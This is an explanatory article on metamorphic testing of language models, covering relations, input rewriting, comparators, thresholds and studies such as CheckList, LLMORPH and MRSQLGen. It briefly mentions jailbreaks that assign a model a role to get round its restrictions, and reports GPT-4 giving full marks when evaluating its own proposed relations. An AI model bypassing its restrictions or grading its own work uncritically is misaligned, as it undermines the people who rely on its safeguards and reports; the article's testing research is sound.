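# Metamorphic testing of language models and agents

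## Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a method of testing software when it is hard to say what the correct output is. The tester runs the software on two or more related inputs and compares the outputs. Some changes to the input should leave the output the same, while others should shift it in an expected direction. Three computer scientists proposed the method in 1998 for ordinary programs. Since 2023 it has spread to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to written instructions (the prompt). It has also spread to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking site.

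Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Testers call this a test oracle, and it may be a specification or a label written by a person. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is expensive. For example, an application might summarise customers' complaints for a shop's support staff. Two good summaries of the same complaint may have few words in common, so comparing a new summary with a stored reference cannot settle whether it is right. A person can read the complaint and judge the summary, but two people may disagree on whether leaving out the order date is a fault.

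The number of tests needed makes this worse. Terragni argues in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) that because language model failures can be rare and can depend on phrasing, confidence often requires testing millions of inputs, more than anyone could hire annotators to label. Terragni also describes a problem that older software did not have. A team that builds on a ready-made model never had to collect labelled examples for training, so it usually has none for testing. Public benchmarks seldom resemble the complaints this shop receives.

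The tester can still check some things without writing down the correct summary. If a customer tells the same story in other words, the summary should report the same facts. If the customer adds a request for a refund, the summary should now mention a refund.

### Relations in place of answers

A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation, or "relation" for short. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs:

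Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, meaning the model, application or agent together with its prompt and settings. A violation occurs when the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs fail Rₒ. If the inputs do not satisfy Rᵢ, the rule does not apply and the tester has to discard the case. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, add that the relation must be a necessary property of the intended function. If a correct system could break the rule, a violation would not show that the system is faulty.

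The simplest case is a program f that squares a number, which should satisfy the relation x₂ = −x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂). A tester who doesn't know the square of 48,217 can run the program on 48,217 and −48,217. If the results differ, the program is faulty. Because negation and numerical equality are both exact, a correct program never violates this relation, as Cho and colleagues point out. But some faulty programs also satisfy it. For example, a program that returns a number's absolute value instead of its square satisfies the relation for every number.

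For a language example, take natural language inference, a task in which the system receives a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" (the hypothesis follows), "contradiction" or "neutral". The relation reads: x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂). Cho and colleagues caught a version of GPT-4 breaking it, with "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. The test ran through the four steps that any metamorphic test has:

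1. The tester chooses a source input. It can come from an existing dataset, from random selection or from knowledge of the field, and it needs no label.
2. The tester transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies Rᵢ. In this case a second language model wrote the paraphrase.
3. The system runs on both inputs. The task instructions stay identical and only the text changes, since otherwise a difference in the outputs might come from the instructions.
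4. A comparator, the procedure that decides whether the outputs stand in the required relation, checks the result. With three fixed labels it only has to see whether two words match.

The source input and its follow-up inputs form a metamorphic group, and the violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of groups run. The method saves effort because the tester writes the rule once and can then apply it to as many inputs as the budget for running the system allows.

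The paraphrase rule is an invariance relation, which requires the output to keep its meaning, label or effect. A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated way, as in the refund example. The distinction in this form comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which tested commercial sentiment classifiers on unlabelled tweets to airlines. The invariance tests swapped one place name for another, which should not change the sentiment. A directional test appended phrases such as "You are lame.", which should not raise the sentiment score. Google's classifier, as of late 2019, failed the invariance tests in 20.8% of cases and the directional test in 34.6%.

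The relation that applies depends on both the edit and the type of output. Zheng and colleagues give the pair "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". If a system answers positive, neutral or negative, the label should not change. But a tester who required equal scores from a system that returns a score from 0 to 1 would report correct behaviour as a fault, because "excellent" is stronger praise.

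### What a violation tells the tester

In the GPT-4 case, the two answers cannot both be right, because a sentence pair and its faithful paraphrase have the same correct label. The violation doesn't show whether the first answer is wrong, the second, or both, as they would be if the correct label were "contradiction". Cho and colleagues had to read the premise to find out. It contained no evidence that the man it described was performing, as he might have been playing at home, so "neutral" was correct and the answer to the paraphrase was wrong. In other cases, the system can just as well get the edited version right and the source input wrong.

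A violation also gives the tester little information about its cause. In ordinary software, a failing test helps the programmer find the faulty line. Terragni notes that a better prompt or an output filter may fix the problem in a language model, but the cause may also lie in billions of parameters that the tester cannot inspect.

A violation indicates a fault only if the relation holds for the group in question and the comparator has judged correctly. If the paraphrase has changed the meaning, or the comparator treats two equivalent answers as different, the test reports a violation even though the system made no error. These false alarms are common in language tasks. When Cho and colleagues checked a sample of their violations by hand, about six in ten were real faults.

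Metamorphic testing can also miss errors, because a wrong output may still satisfy the relation, as happened with the absolute-value program. Similarly, a language model that firmly holds a false belief about the year of a treaty can give the same wrong year for five phrasings of the question, which satisfies the invariance relation. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which weak relations let important failures through and strong ones raise false alarms. For squaring, the tester can partly avoid this trade-off by adding more exact relations. In language, few relations are exact, and adding more also creates more chances of a false alarm.

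### From shortest paths to language models

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers study the tests that reveal an error and set aside those that pass, though a program that passes a test may still contain faults. They proposed using each test to build the next one. Their clearest example of a missing oracle is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, since the answer is hard to check when the network is large. If the network has no one-way links, a tester can check that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. If the returned path runs through a point v, the tester can also check that the distances from x to v and from v to y add up to the total. The second check uses the program's own output to build its follow-up inputs, which the definition above doesn't allow but a more general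 one does.

Another example from Chen and colleagues shows why testing should continue after a program gives a correct answer. A program for solving linear equations had a fault in one elimination step but still returned the right solution to a system of three equations. Substituting the solution back into the equations would have confirmed it. When the testers swapped the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that no solution existed. Chen and colleagues wrote of "expected results" for new test cases, not yet of metamorphic relations, and designed each new test to catch a particular mistake that programmers tend to make. Testers of language models have no such list of coding mistakes and mostly derive their relations from the task, based on how a change of wording should affect an answer.

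Metamorphic testing came late to natural-language systems. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 on and found no qualifying study of such systems before 2018. CheckList, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, then gave the idea a practical form. It is a grid with linguistic capabilities, such as negation or vocabulary, as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues credit two of these types, invariance and directional tests, to metamorphic testing. The third type consists of small labelled examples and is not metamorphic.

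In a controlled study, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a model. Those with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without, but everyone wrote only tests with labelled answers because time was short. A five-hour session with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment classifier provides better support for metamorphic tests. The team devised about 30 tests, roughly half of them metamorphic (invariance or directional), and found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though it had already tested the product at length.

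In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) applied the approach to large language models and tried to generate relations in bulk from five templates. One requires equal outputs after an edit, and another requires different outputs. A third requires a whole set of outputs to equal the original, for instance when users from different demographic groups ask the same question. The last two replace equality with a distance that must stay below a threshold, for a single output or for a set. They combined these templates with 13 kinds of edit, from swapped letters to replaced sentences, and with six tasks: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, news classification, question answering, summarisation and information retrieval. They examined robustness, fairness, consistency under repetition, and efficiency, where the relation concerns response time instead of text. They deliberately left out correctness.

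METAL produced 273 relations, but that count overstates their variety. Of these, 240 concern robustness, and they come from ten edits per task, each produced in four ways (by the framework's own code or by one of three language models), across six tasks. The models tested were PaLM, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, all long superseded. Llama 2 violated the summarisation relations in 99% of runs. A rate that high gives some reason to suspect the relation or the threshold as well as the model, and Cho and colleagues observe that METAL involved no manual check for false alarms.

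In 2026, Zheng, Chen and colleagues published a systematic survey of the field. They searched for papers up to 30 April 2026, screened 135 in detail, kept 76 and added 17 by following citations, for a total of 93 studies. Of these, 70 test language models or systems built on them, and 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, for example by proposing relations, so eleven must do both. Most of the growth came after 2024. The total depends on broad inclusion criteria, since the survey also counts studies that use metamorphic transformations as a core mechanism but call them something else. In the same year, Terragni still described testing language models this way as "surprisingly understudied".

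### Neighbouring methods

A labelled benchmark measures accuracy by comparing each output with a stored answer. A low violation rate does not imply high accuracy. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything never violates an invariance relation but is useless, which is one reason to include directional relations in a test set. Ribeiro and colleagues offered their tests as a complement to benchmarks, which seems right given how many errors a relation can miss.

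Adversarial attacks often use the same edits as metamorphic tests, such as typos and synonyms. An attacker tries edits until one makes the system fail, whereas a metamorphic tester fixes the type of edit in advance, applies it to every source input and counts the violations. An attack therefore shows that a failure exists, while a violation rate estimates how often violations, including false alarms, occur among inputs like those sampled. Hyun and colleagues nevertheless report their violation rate as an "attack success rate", the term used for adversarial attacks. Attacks on the prompt, such as jailbreaks that assign the model a role to get round its restrictions, differ more from metamorphic tests because they change the instructions that a test like the GPT-4 one holds fixed.

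Differential testing also works without labels, by giving the same input to two different systems and looking for disagreement. Metamorphic testing needs only one system and varies the input instead. The literature doesn't always follow this distinction either. Zheng and colleagues include MetaCompress, which compares a compressed model of code with the larger model it was trained to imitate and treats the expected similarity of their outputs as a metamorphic relation.

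The method most similar to metamorphic testing is repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt several times. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to probabilities it has computed. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens come up more often, while near zero the model almost always picks the most probable one.

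SelfCheckGPT, an early detector of invented facts, relies only on repeated sampling from the same prompt and treats disagreement among the samples as a warning sign. Hyun and colleagues include repetition in their templates as an edit that leaves the input unchanged. This is formally valid, but it tests only the randomness of generation, not the response to a changed input. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a system that gives the same sentence different labels on different runs will sometimes label a sentence and its paraphrase differently through the same randomness.

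## Making the follow-up input

A follow-up input is useful only if the transformation changed what the tester meant to change and nothing else the task depends on. Unlike the relation in the squaring example, a relation for language is "more of a guideline", as Cho and colleagues put it, and two testers may implement it differently. One relation in their catalogue requires the tester to "replace keywords with unrelated terms", but the tester must decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated.

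A transformation can change the input too much when the answer should stay the same, or too little when the answer should change. When Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand, these errors were the most common cause of false alarms.

Their catalogue contains 191 relations for 24 language tasks, collected from 44 papers. They implemented 36 of these and ran more than 560,000 metamorphic groups on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. The table gives the violation rates, including false alarms, for the most common edits, averaged over models and tasks.

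| Edit | What changes | What must stay the same | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise | Letters, spacing or capitals | Each word is still recognisable | 10–23%, depending on the noise |
| Synonym substitution | Single words | Whatever the task measures | 19% |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the whole text | All the facts | 17% |
| Back-translation | The wording, by way of another language | All the facts | 16% |
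| Irrelevant sentence at the end | Length and context | The original text and its correct answer | 11% |

### Editing the text

Character noise imitates typing or scanning errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key. In one of Cho and colleagues' failing cases, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The edit destroyed "capital", the one word that identifies the fact being requested. Replying "unknown" would be reasonable, but the test would report a violation.

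Milder noise can expose real faults. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool behind the study and gives an example with GPT-4o. The model had to name the features that glaciers form, using only a passage about a glacier forming in an area called a cirque. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage did not include that fact, so GPT-4o's answer of "unknown" was correct. When the tool added random spaces, the answer changed to "cirque".

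Adding noise to a question can also be a weaker test than it seems if the model has memorised the original, because the model may answer correctly even if it couldn't have done so from the garbled text alone. Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered badly garbled inputs too well, and they suspect that the models had been trained on the public test data.

Whether a word can safely be replaced with a synonym depends on the task. If a passage calls a film "great" and the question asks who directed it, changing "great" to "superb" cannot affect the correct answer. In sentiment analysis, a synonym may raise the score, as when "excellent" replaces "good", and LLMORPH treats two scores as equal only if they are within 0.1 of each other.

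A paraphrase changes many words at once, so it is more likely to lose a fact. Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle arrived on Tuesday with a cracked lid," and the paraphrase is "The kettle came with a cracked lid." A correct summary of the second version cannot include Tuesday, so a test that expects the same facts in both summaries will wrongly report an error in the system.

Back-translation, which translates the text into another language and back, has the same weakness. It can also lose distinctions that the other language doesn't make. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She refused the refund" may come back as "He refused the refund". This matters if the question is which of two customers refused.

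Adding text leaves the original intact, but the added text has to be irrelevant to the task. Cho and colleagues appended random sentences from a website for three of their four tasks. They left out sentiment analysis, where a gloomy sentence could rightly lower the score. An added sentence could also change the correct answer in the other tasks. For example, adding "The audience clapped when he finished" to the premise about the man who might have been playing at home would change the correct label from "neutral" to "entailment".

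### Code or a language model as the rewriter

Cho and colleagues used code for simple edits, such as adding spaces or appending a sentence, and Hermes 2 for more complex ones, such as paraphrasing. They gave Hermes 2 the same instruction and few examples for all tasks. Their list of relations implemented in code doesn't include misspelling, so "apitpul" seems to have come from Hermes 2. They used a code library to produce keyboard slips.

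A tester who makes the follow-up input with code knows exactly what the code does and can easily repeat it. But code that swaps letters at random doesn't account for which word a question depends on. Even rules that look safe can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of defect-detection tools which found that many publicly shared transformations of program code changed the program's behaviour, though all were supposed to preserve it.

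Cho and colleagues used a language model to rewrite inputs because it produces grammatical text. With code alone, they would have had to check each edited sentence for grammar and sense. But their model, Hermes 2, had no way to fix the random seed, so the same instruction could produce different paraphrases. They saw no significant differences when they repeated some rewrites, but they did not formally validate the model as a rewriter.

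As a compromise, the language model can write a transformation program instead of the follow-up inputs. Zheng and colleagues describe work in which a model takes pairs of inputs that developers have already written into their tests, such as a date and the day after it, and generalises them into reusable code. A tester can review that code once and then run it on any number of inputs. This approach suits dates and numbers better than paraphrasing, which is hard to write as a program.

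### When a model is tested on its own rewrites

Hermes 2 was also one of the three models under test, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. By default, LLMORPH has the model under test rewrite its own inputs, but the user can choose another model.

The main danger when a model paraphrases its own test question is that the same misunderstanding can affect both the paraphrase and the answers. Suppose a model takes "inflammable" to mean fireproof. Asked to paraphrase a question about an inflammable sofa, it writes "fireproof sofa", and it then gives the same safety advice for both. The test passes because the outputs agree, although the inputs have opposite meanings and the advice about the inflammable sofa is dangerous. A different rewriter would probably have written "flammable", and the two answers might then have differed.

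A model may also handle its own phrasing better than a customer's, which would lower its violation rate. Cho and colleagues' results show no visible advantage for Hermes 2, which had the highest rate of the three models at 21%, compared with 18% for Llama 3 and 14% for GPT-4. But Hermes 2 may be the weakest of the three, which could hide an advantage from handling its own phrasing.

The three models received identical follow-up inputs. If a tester compares two models with LLMORPH's default setting, each model gets a different set, so a difference in violation rates may come from the rewrites rather than the models. It is safer to pick a separate rewriter, save its output and run every model on the same file.

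### Filtering out bad rewrites

Testers can check follow-up inputs before using them. LLMORPH lets each relation have extra conditions on its inputs and outputs, and it flags groups that fail them. These conditions work for simple properties, but they aren't enough to check whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning. Three checks are useful for that, and it makes sense to run them from least to most resource-intensive.

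The first check uses a classifier for natural language inference to test entailment in both directions:

1. Give the classifier the source text as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis. If the answer isn't "entailment", the rewrite has probably added or altered a fact, so discard it.
2. Swap the two texts and ask again. If the source no longer follows from the rewrite, the rewrite has probably lost a fact, so discard it.
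3. Keep the rewrites that pass both times.

The kettle paraphrase without "Tuesday" passes step 1 and fails step 2. A rewrite that blames the courier for the cracked lid fails step 1. The check misses changes that leave the facts alone, such as an angrier tone, which matters if the task is sentiment analysis. The classifier can also make mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it answered inconsistently on a sentence pair and its paraphrase. The tester also has to adapt the check to the edit. If the edit adds text, the new version should pass only step 2, because it is meant to contain something new. Questions are neither true nor false, so the tester would have to turn them into statements first.

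In the second check, a different language model is given the task and both inputs, and judges whether the inputs must have the same correct answer. Because it has the task, it can reject "superb" for sentiment scores and accept it for a question about the director. It will miss errors that it shares with the rewriter, which are more likely if one company built both. It may also accept too much noise. A strong model can infer "capital" from "the apitpul of Chile" and approve an input that many readers would find baffling.

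As a last check, people read a random sample of the inputs, ideally two people working independently and without seeing the system's outputs. They can catch errors that both models missed, but only in the sample, so this check estimates how many bad inputs remain in the rest without removing them. If the readers find no errors in 20 inputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they find none in 300, the limit falls to about 1%.

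### Changing the file format

People often give language models files, which can hold the same record as plain text or as a table. A transformation from one layout to the other must preserve every value and the links between values. A converter that treats order number 00417 as a quantity and writes 417 has failed, because the follow-up input now refers to a different order.

In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba that accept uploaded documents. They took 250 cases from each of four datasets: medical licensing questions, patient records, decisions that might involve discrimination, and credit-card defaults. A program converted each case into plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a table with values separated by commas). They ran each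 version three times on each service, for a total of 48,000 runs.

They checked three relations. The decision should be the same in every format, the evidence cited for it should overlap between formats, and a case that gets consistent decisions over three runs in one format should get them in the others too. On average, 41.33% of cases violated the first relation, 25.14% the second and 45.33% the third. In over a third of the violations of the second relation, the decision stayed the same, so a user looking only at the decision would have missed them.

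In one example, the OpenAI service had to decide which of two patients needed care first. Given their record as plain text, it cited a leg fracture and correctly gave both patients equal priority. When the same record was formatted as CSV, it cited the patients' jobs and put one patient first.

CSV caused the most problems overall. On the patient records, average accuracy was 93.05% with plain text and 67.92% with CSV. Alibaba's service had the largest drop, at 56 percentage points (the abstract gives 53.63%). Decisions can also differ between formats even when average accuracy is similar. Anthropic's service scored 55.43% on the medical questions in Markdown and 57.16% in JSON, but its decisions differed between the two formats in 16.14% of cases.

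The conversions look sound. Two experts checked 20 sets of converted files and found the content consistent in all of them. A sample this small is more reassuring for conversions than it would be for paraphrases, because a bug in a conversion program tends to affect many files in the same way.

The 41% figure counts a case as a violation if any two of the four formats disagree, so it is higher than a rate for a single edit and can't be compared with the table above. Some of the disagreement must also be random, since the decisions for CSV files often changed from one run to the next. The OpenAI service ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared.

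Zhang and colleagues also tried converting every document to the format that had worked best for that service and task. This cut decision violations by 44 percentage points on average across two datasets, whereas taking a majority vote over three runs cut them by 7. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that conversion helps than the drop in violations, because files in one format can hardly disagree across formats. On the patient records, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 69.93% with CSV to 98.67% with Markdown.

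### Relations proposed by language models

Language models can also propose the relations. Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT suggested relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including ones for systems that nobody had tested this way, but a large share were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced valid relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible ones that were incorrect.

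A model could also screen the proposed relations. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, asked GPT-4 for eight relations for each of nine systems, from a sine function to a self-parking car. Human experts and a version of GPT-4 set up as an evaluator then scored the relations by the same criteria. The evaluator gave the relations for all nine systems the full 3 points for correctness, while the experts' averages ranged from 1.6 to 2.7.

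Some of this gap reflects style, since the experts also took off points for relations that merely restated what the program does. But some relations were unusable. One required the car to "appropriately adjust" its parking strategy to the size of the vehicle, without defining what counts as appropriate. Another was the false claim that shortening a link off the shortest path cannot change the shortest path, when the shortened link may create a shorter route. A screen that gives every relation full marks cannot filter out the bad ones, and here GPT-4 was in effect marking its own work. Zhang, Towey and colleagues recommend using the model for a quick first pass on criteria such as novelty and leaving correctness to people.

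Relations that a model derives from documentation still need review. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 four technical documents about Siemens engineering software. A single request had produced nothing meaningful, so they had GPT-4 first read a document, then pick out sentences about inputs and outputs, and then turn those into relations. Three Siemens practitioners gave 64 assessments of the resulting 50 relations. They found the relation easy to understand in 49 assessments and relevant to testing in 41, but agreed in only 18 that it helped them work out the expected outputs. One practitioner called the relations too generic to derive tests from.

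In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 translated ten existing relations into executable code. Of the 136 statements, 107 were correct, so each relation had about three faulty statements on average. One faulty statement checked that a web page was an error page when it should have checked that it was not.

None of these studies had a model propose relations for testing another language model, where the rules are less exact and mistakes are probably harder to spot. Shin and colleagues argue that reviewing relations takes less work than reviewing individual tests, because one approved relation applies to many inputs. For the same reason, a bad relation that the reviewer misses can raise false alarms on all of those inputs.

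## Deciding whether two outputs agree

For an invariance relation, the comparator has to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. Cho and colleagues distinguish syntactic equivalence, where the outputs have the same form, from semantic equivalence, where they have the same meaning. Syntactic equivalence is enough for one-word labels, but free text needs semantic equivalence, which is much harder to check automatically.

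The table lists the common comparators, starting with the most literal. Execution comes last because it compares what generated code does instead of how it is written.

| Comparator | What goes in | What comes out | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Two labels or short strings | Same or different | Treats "35" and "the answer is 35" as different |
| Numeric tolerance | Two numbers and a permitted gap | Within the gap or not | Ignores a small change that matters to the application |
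| Embedding similarity | Two texts | A similarity score | Gives a high score to similar sentences with opposite meanings |
| Entailment model | Two texts, as premise and hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Reports a difference when one answer only adds a detail |
| Language model as judge | The question and both answers | A verdict or a score | Rejects an unusual wording of the same answer |
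| Execution | Two programs or queries, and data to run them on | Two sets of results | Misses a difference that the data doesn't bring out |

### From matching labels to judging meaning

Exact match works well if the system keeps to a fixed set of labels. In natural language inference, Cho and colleagues found no comparison errors among the violations they checked by hand. Without a fixed format, even numerical answers can be hard to extract. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, automatic rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of the outputs for questions with whole-number answers.

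A numeric tolerance suits scores, such as LLMORPH's sentiment scores, which may differ by up to 0.1. The right tolerance depends on how the application uses the score. If a shop sends every complaint that scores below 0.5 to a manager, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes whether a manager sees the complaint, but the two scores still count as agreeing under a tolerance of 0.1.

For free text, LLMORPH uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The comparator then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

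similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But the vectors reflect sentence structure as well as meaning. Using MeTMaP, a metamorphic test of vector matching, Zheng and colleagues found that matching often ranks a sentence with a similar structure above one with the right meaning. "We approved the refund" and "We refused the refund" differ in only one word, so they may score high.

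An entailment model can detect that contradiction. The two-way check used for rewrites also works on outputs, but it reports a violation even when one summary leaves out a detail. A more lenient rule reports only contradictions, but it would accept "The lid was cracked" and "The parcel came late" as summaries of the same complaint.

Some answers agree only in the context of a question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which have no words in common but were equivalent answers to the question. A language model acting as judge can take the question into account. In the method described in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge reads the question, an answer and a reference answer, and gives 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for an exact match. It scores the pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders,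 to offset any preference for one position. The final score is the average of the two divided by 4, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. In a metamorphic test, the follow-up output would replace the reference, and the tester would still have to decide whether 0.75 counts as agreement.

### Choosing a threshold

Embedding similarity raises the same problem. LLMORPH treats two texts as equivalent if they score above 0.8 and as different if they score below 0.4. Cho and colleagues first applied a single threshold of 0.6, inspired by METAL, to a preliminary set of output pairs. After checking the pairs by hand, they chose the two values that kept 75% of the true positives (violations that were real faults) and lost the rest.

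A made-up example shows the effect of moving the threshold. An invariance test produces eight pairs of answers. Four pairs agree in meaning and score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30. The other four disagree and score 0.92, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.20. The comparator reports every pair that scores below the threshold as a violation.

| Threshold | False alarms among the 4 pairs that agree | Missed errors among the 4 pairs that disagree |
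|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 3 | 0 |

At 0.80, the comparator reports three of the four real errors, which meets the 75% target. But the target doesn't limit false alarms, and two of the five reported violations are false.

When a relation requires the answer to change, the comparator reports pairs that score above the threshold, so lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. Cho and colleagues say they used separate thresholds to reduce false alarms, but both thresholds make the tool report more violations than a threshold of 0.6 would. With their thresholds, a pair that scores exactly 0.6 fails whether the relation requires the same answer or a different one.

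No threshold can sort the eight pairs correctly, because one pair that agrees scores 0.30 and one that disagrees scores 0.92. The first recurring failure in LLMORPH also involves pairs that agree but score low. Under its question-answering prompt, the model should write "unknown" if it cannot answer. If it does so for the source input but writes "The passage does not say" for the follow-up, the meaning is the same but the similarity is low. Such pairs caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many answers that differ in meaning. It is safer to convert the usual ways of declining to answer into a single label before comparing. The test would still catch a change from "unknown" to "cirque".

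The second failure comes from assuming that a question has only one correct answer. A model asked how Charles II of England was related to Charles I may answer "son" for one input and "successor" for the other. Charles II was both, but the two words differ in meaning, so even a perfect judge of meaning would report a difference. The tester therefore has to change the test. One option is to ask for every relation between the two men and compare the answers as sets. Another is to report only answers that cannot both be true, but this misses some errors. For example, "son" and "adviser" could both be true of the same man, so the test would report nothing even if one of them were false.

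### Running the outputs instead of comparing their text

If the output is code, the tester can run both versions and compare the results, so two programs can agree even if they use different names and methods. For agents, the tester can similarly compare the state that each run leaves behind, such as the bookings it has made.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, ran programs written by GPT-4 to find the faulty ones. They took 164 small Python tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. Each task has a function name with its inputs, a description and some examples. GPT-4 paraphrased only the description, so that all the programs would accept the same data. It then wrote one program from the original task and one from each of five paraphrases.

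Wang and Zhu used a fuzzer, a tool that searches for inputs that reach as much of a program's code as possible, to generate 20 inputs from the original program. They then ran all six programs on these inputs. The method flagged the original if more than half of the paraphrase programs produced a different output from it on at least one input.

GPT-4 had written 24 faulty programs. The method flagged 30 programs, of which 18 were faulty and 12 were correct. Of the 134 programs it didn't flag, 128 (95.5%) were correct, compared with 85.4% of all the programs. A stricter rule, which flagged the original program after any difference, caught 20 of the 24 faulty programs but raised the share of correct programs flagged from 8.6% to 22.1%. Counting disagreements therefore involves the same trade-off as a similarity threshold. When Wang and Zhu ran the original prompt five times instead of paraphrasing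 it, they caught only 14 of the faulty programs.

The method missed faulty programs mainly because the paraphrases were too similar to the original. One task asked how many *n*-digit numbers begin or end with 1. The paraphrases barely changed the wording, and all the programs had the same fault. The false alarms mostly came from paraphrases that resembled each other more than they resembled the original, so a majority could share the same mistake. For example, the instruction to remove all elements that "occur more than once" became "Eliminate any duplicate integers", which a programmer could read as keeping one copy of each. Given [1, 2, 2, 3], the original requires [1, 3], while the other reading gives [1, 2, 3]. Execution correctly shows that these results differ, but it doesn't show that the paraphrase changed the task.

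Database queries allow relations other than equality, because their results are sets of rows. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, built a tool called MRSQLGen for queries that a model writes from a user's question. In their example, the user asks which customers placed orders in 2024. The model's query looks for the date "2024", but the database stores full dates, so the query returns nothing. The tool then has the model write queries for related questions and runs them on the same database:

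- For orders in May 2024, the result must be a subset of the original result. The new query returns Bob and Charlie, who aren't in the empty original result, so this is a violation.
- For orders from 2023 to 2024, the result must be a superset. The new query returns four customers, and any set contains the empty set, so the relation holds.
- For the same question with an instruction to work step by step, the results must be equal. The new query returns four customers, so this is a violation.

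MRSQLGen has 26 rewriting rules and picks those that fit the errors it finds in similar past queries. It flags a query if more than 80% of the rewrites violate their relations, a threshold Lin and colleagues chose by experiment. Only two of the three rewrites above violate their relations, so those three alone would not be enough to flag the query.

The table shows how well the tool detected faulty queries written by GPT-4o on two benchmarks, Spider and the harder Bird. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty queries that the tool flagged.

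| Method | Spider: precision | Spider: recall | Bird: precision | Bird: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSQLGen, 80% threshold | 78% | 56% | 70% | 69% |
| MRSQLGen, any violation | 73% | 57% | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 72% | 37% | 60% | 45% |

Flagging a query after any violation caught many more faults on Bird, although half of the flags were wrong, and made little difference on Spider. GPT-5.1's task was harder than a comparator's because it had to judge each query against the user's question without seeing any results. Across the five models that Lin and colleagues tested, none of them recent, MRSQLGen's precision ranged from 48% to 91%. The model that rewrote the questions caused some of the false alarms by introducing errors.

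Comparing execution results can also miss a difference between queries. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) gives an example of two queries that are identical except that one selects people aged "34 or over" and the other people "over 34". They return the same rows from any database that contains no matching person aged exactly 34. Such coincidences may be rare in practice. Lin and colleagues inspected 100 queries that were worded differently from the reference query but returned the same result, and found 98 correct.

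### How often model judges are wrong

Summaries and answers can't be executed, so testers often need a model judge. Its error rate depends heavily on the task. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 compared answers with a known correct number and agreed with rule-based grading in 99.31% of 70,431 runs. It was too lenient in 0.50% and too strict in 0.19%. These cases were easy because they included only answers that the rules could extract. On questions about scientific documents in *SciEGQA* (2025), the majority vote of several judges matched human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers, or 92%.

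For legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), agreement was 88.3%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference.

When real disagreements are rare, an error rate like this can make most reported violations false alarms. The legal judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. Suppose a comparator with the same error rates checks 1,000 metamorphic groups under an invariance relation, and 50 of them contain real disagreements. It would correctly report about 48 of those 50, but would also report about 143 of the 950 groups whose outputs agree. Three-quarters of the reported violations would be false alarms, even though the comparator was right about 86% of the groups. A tester therefore needs to know both how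 often the comparator is too strict and how often it is too lenient, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

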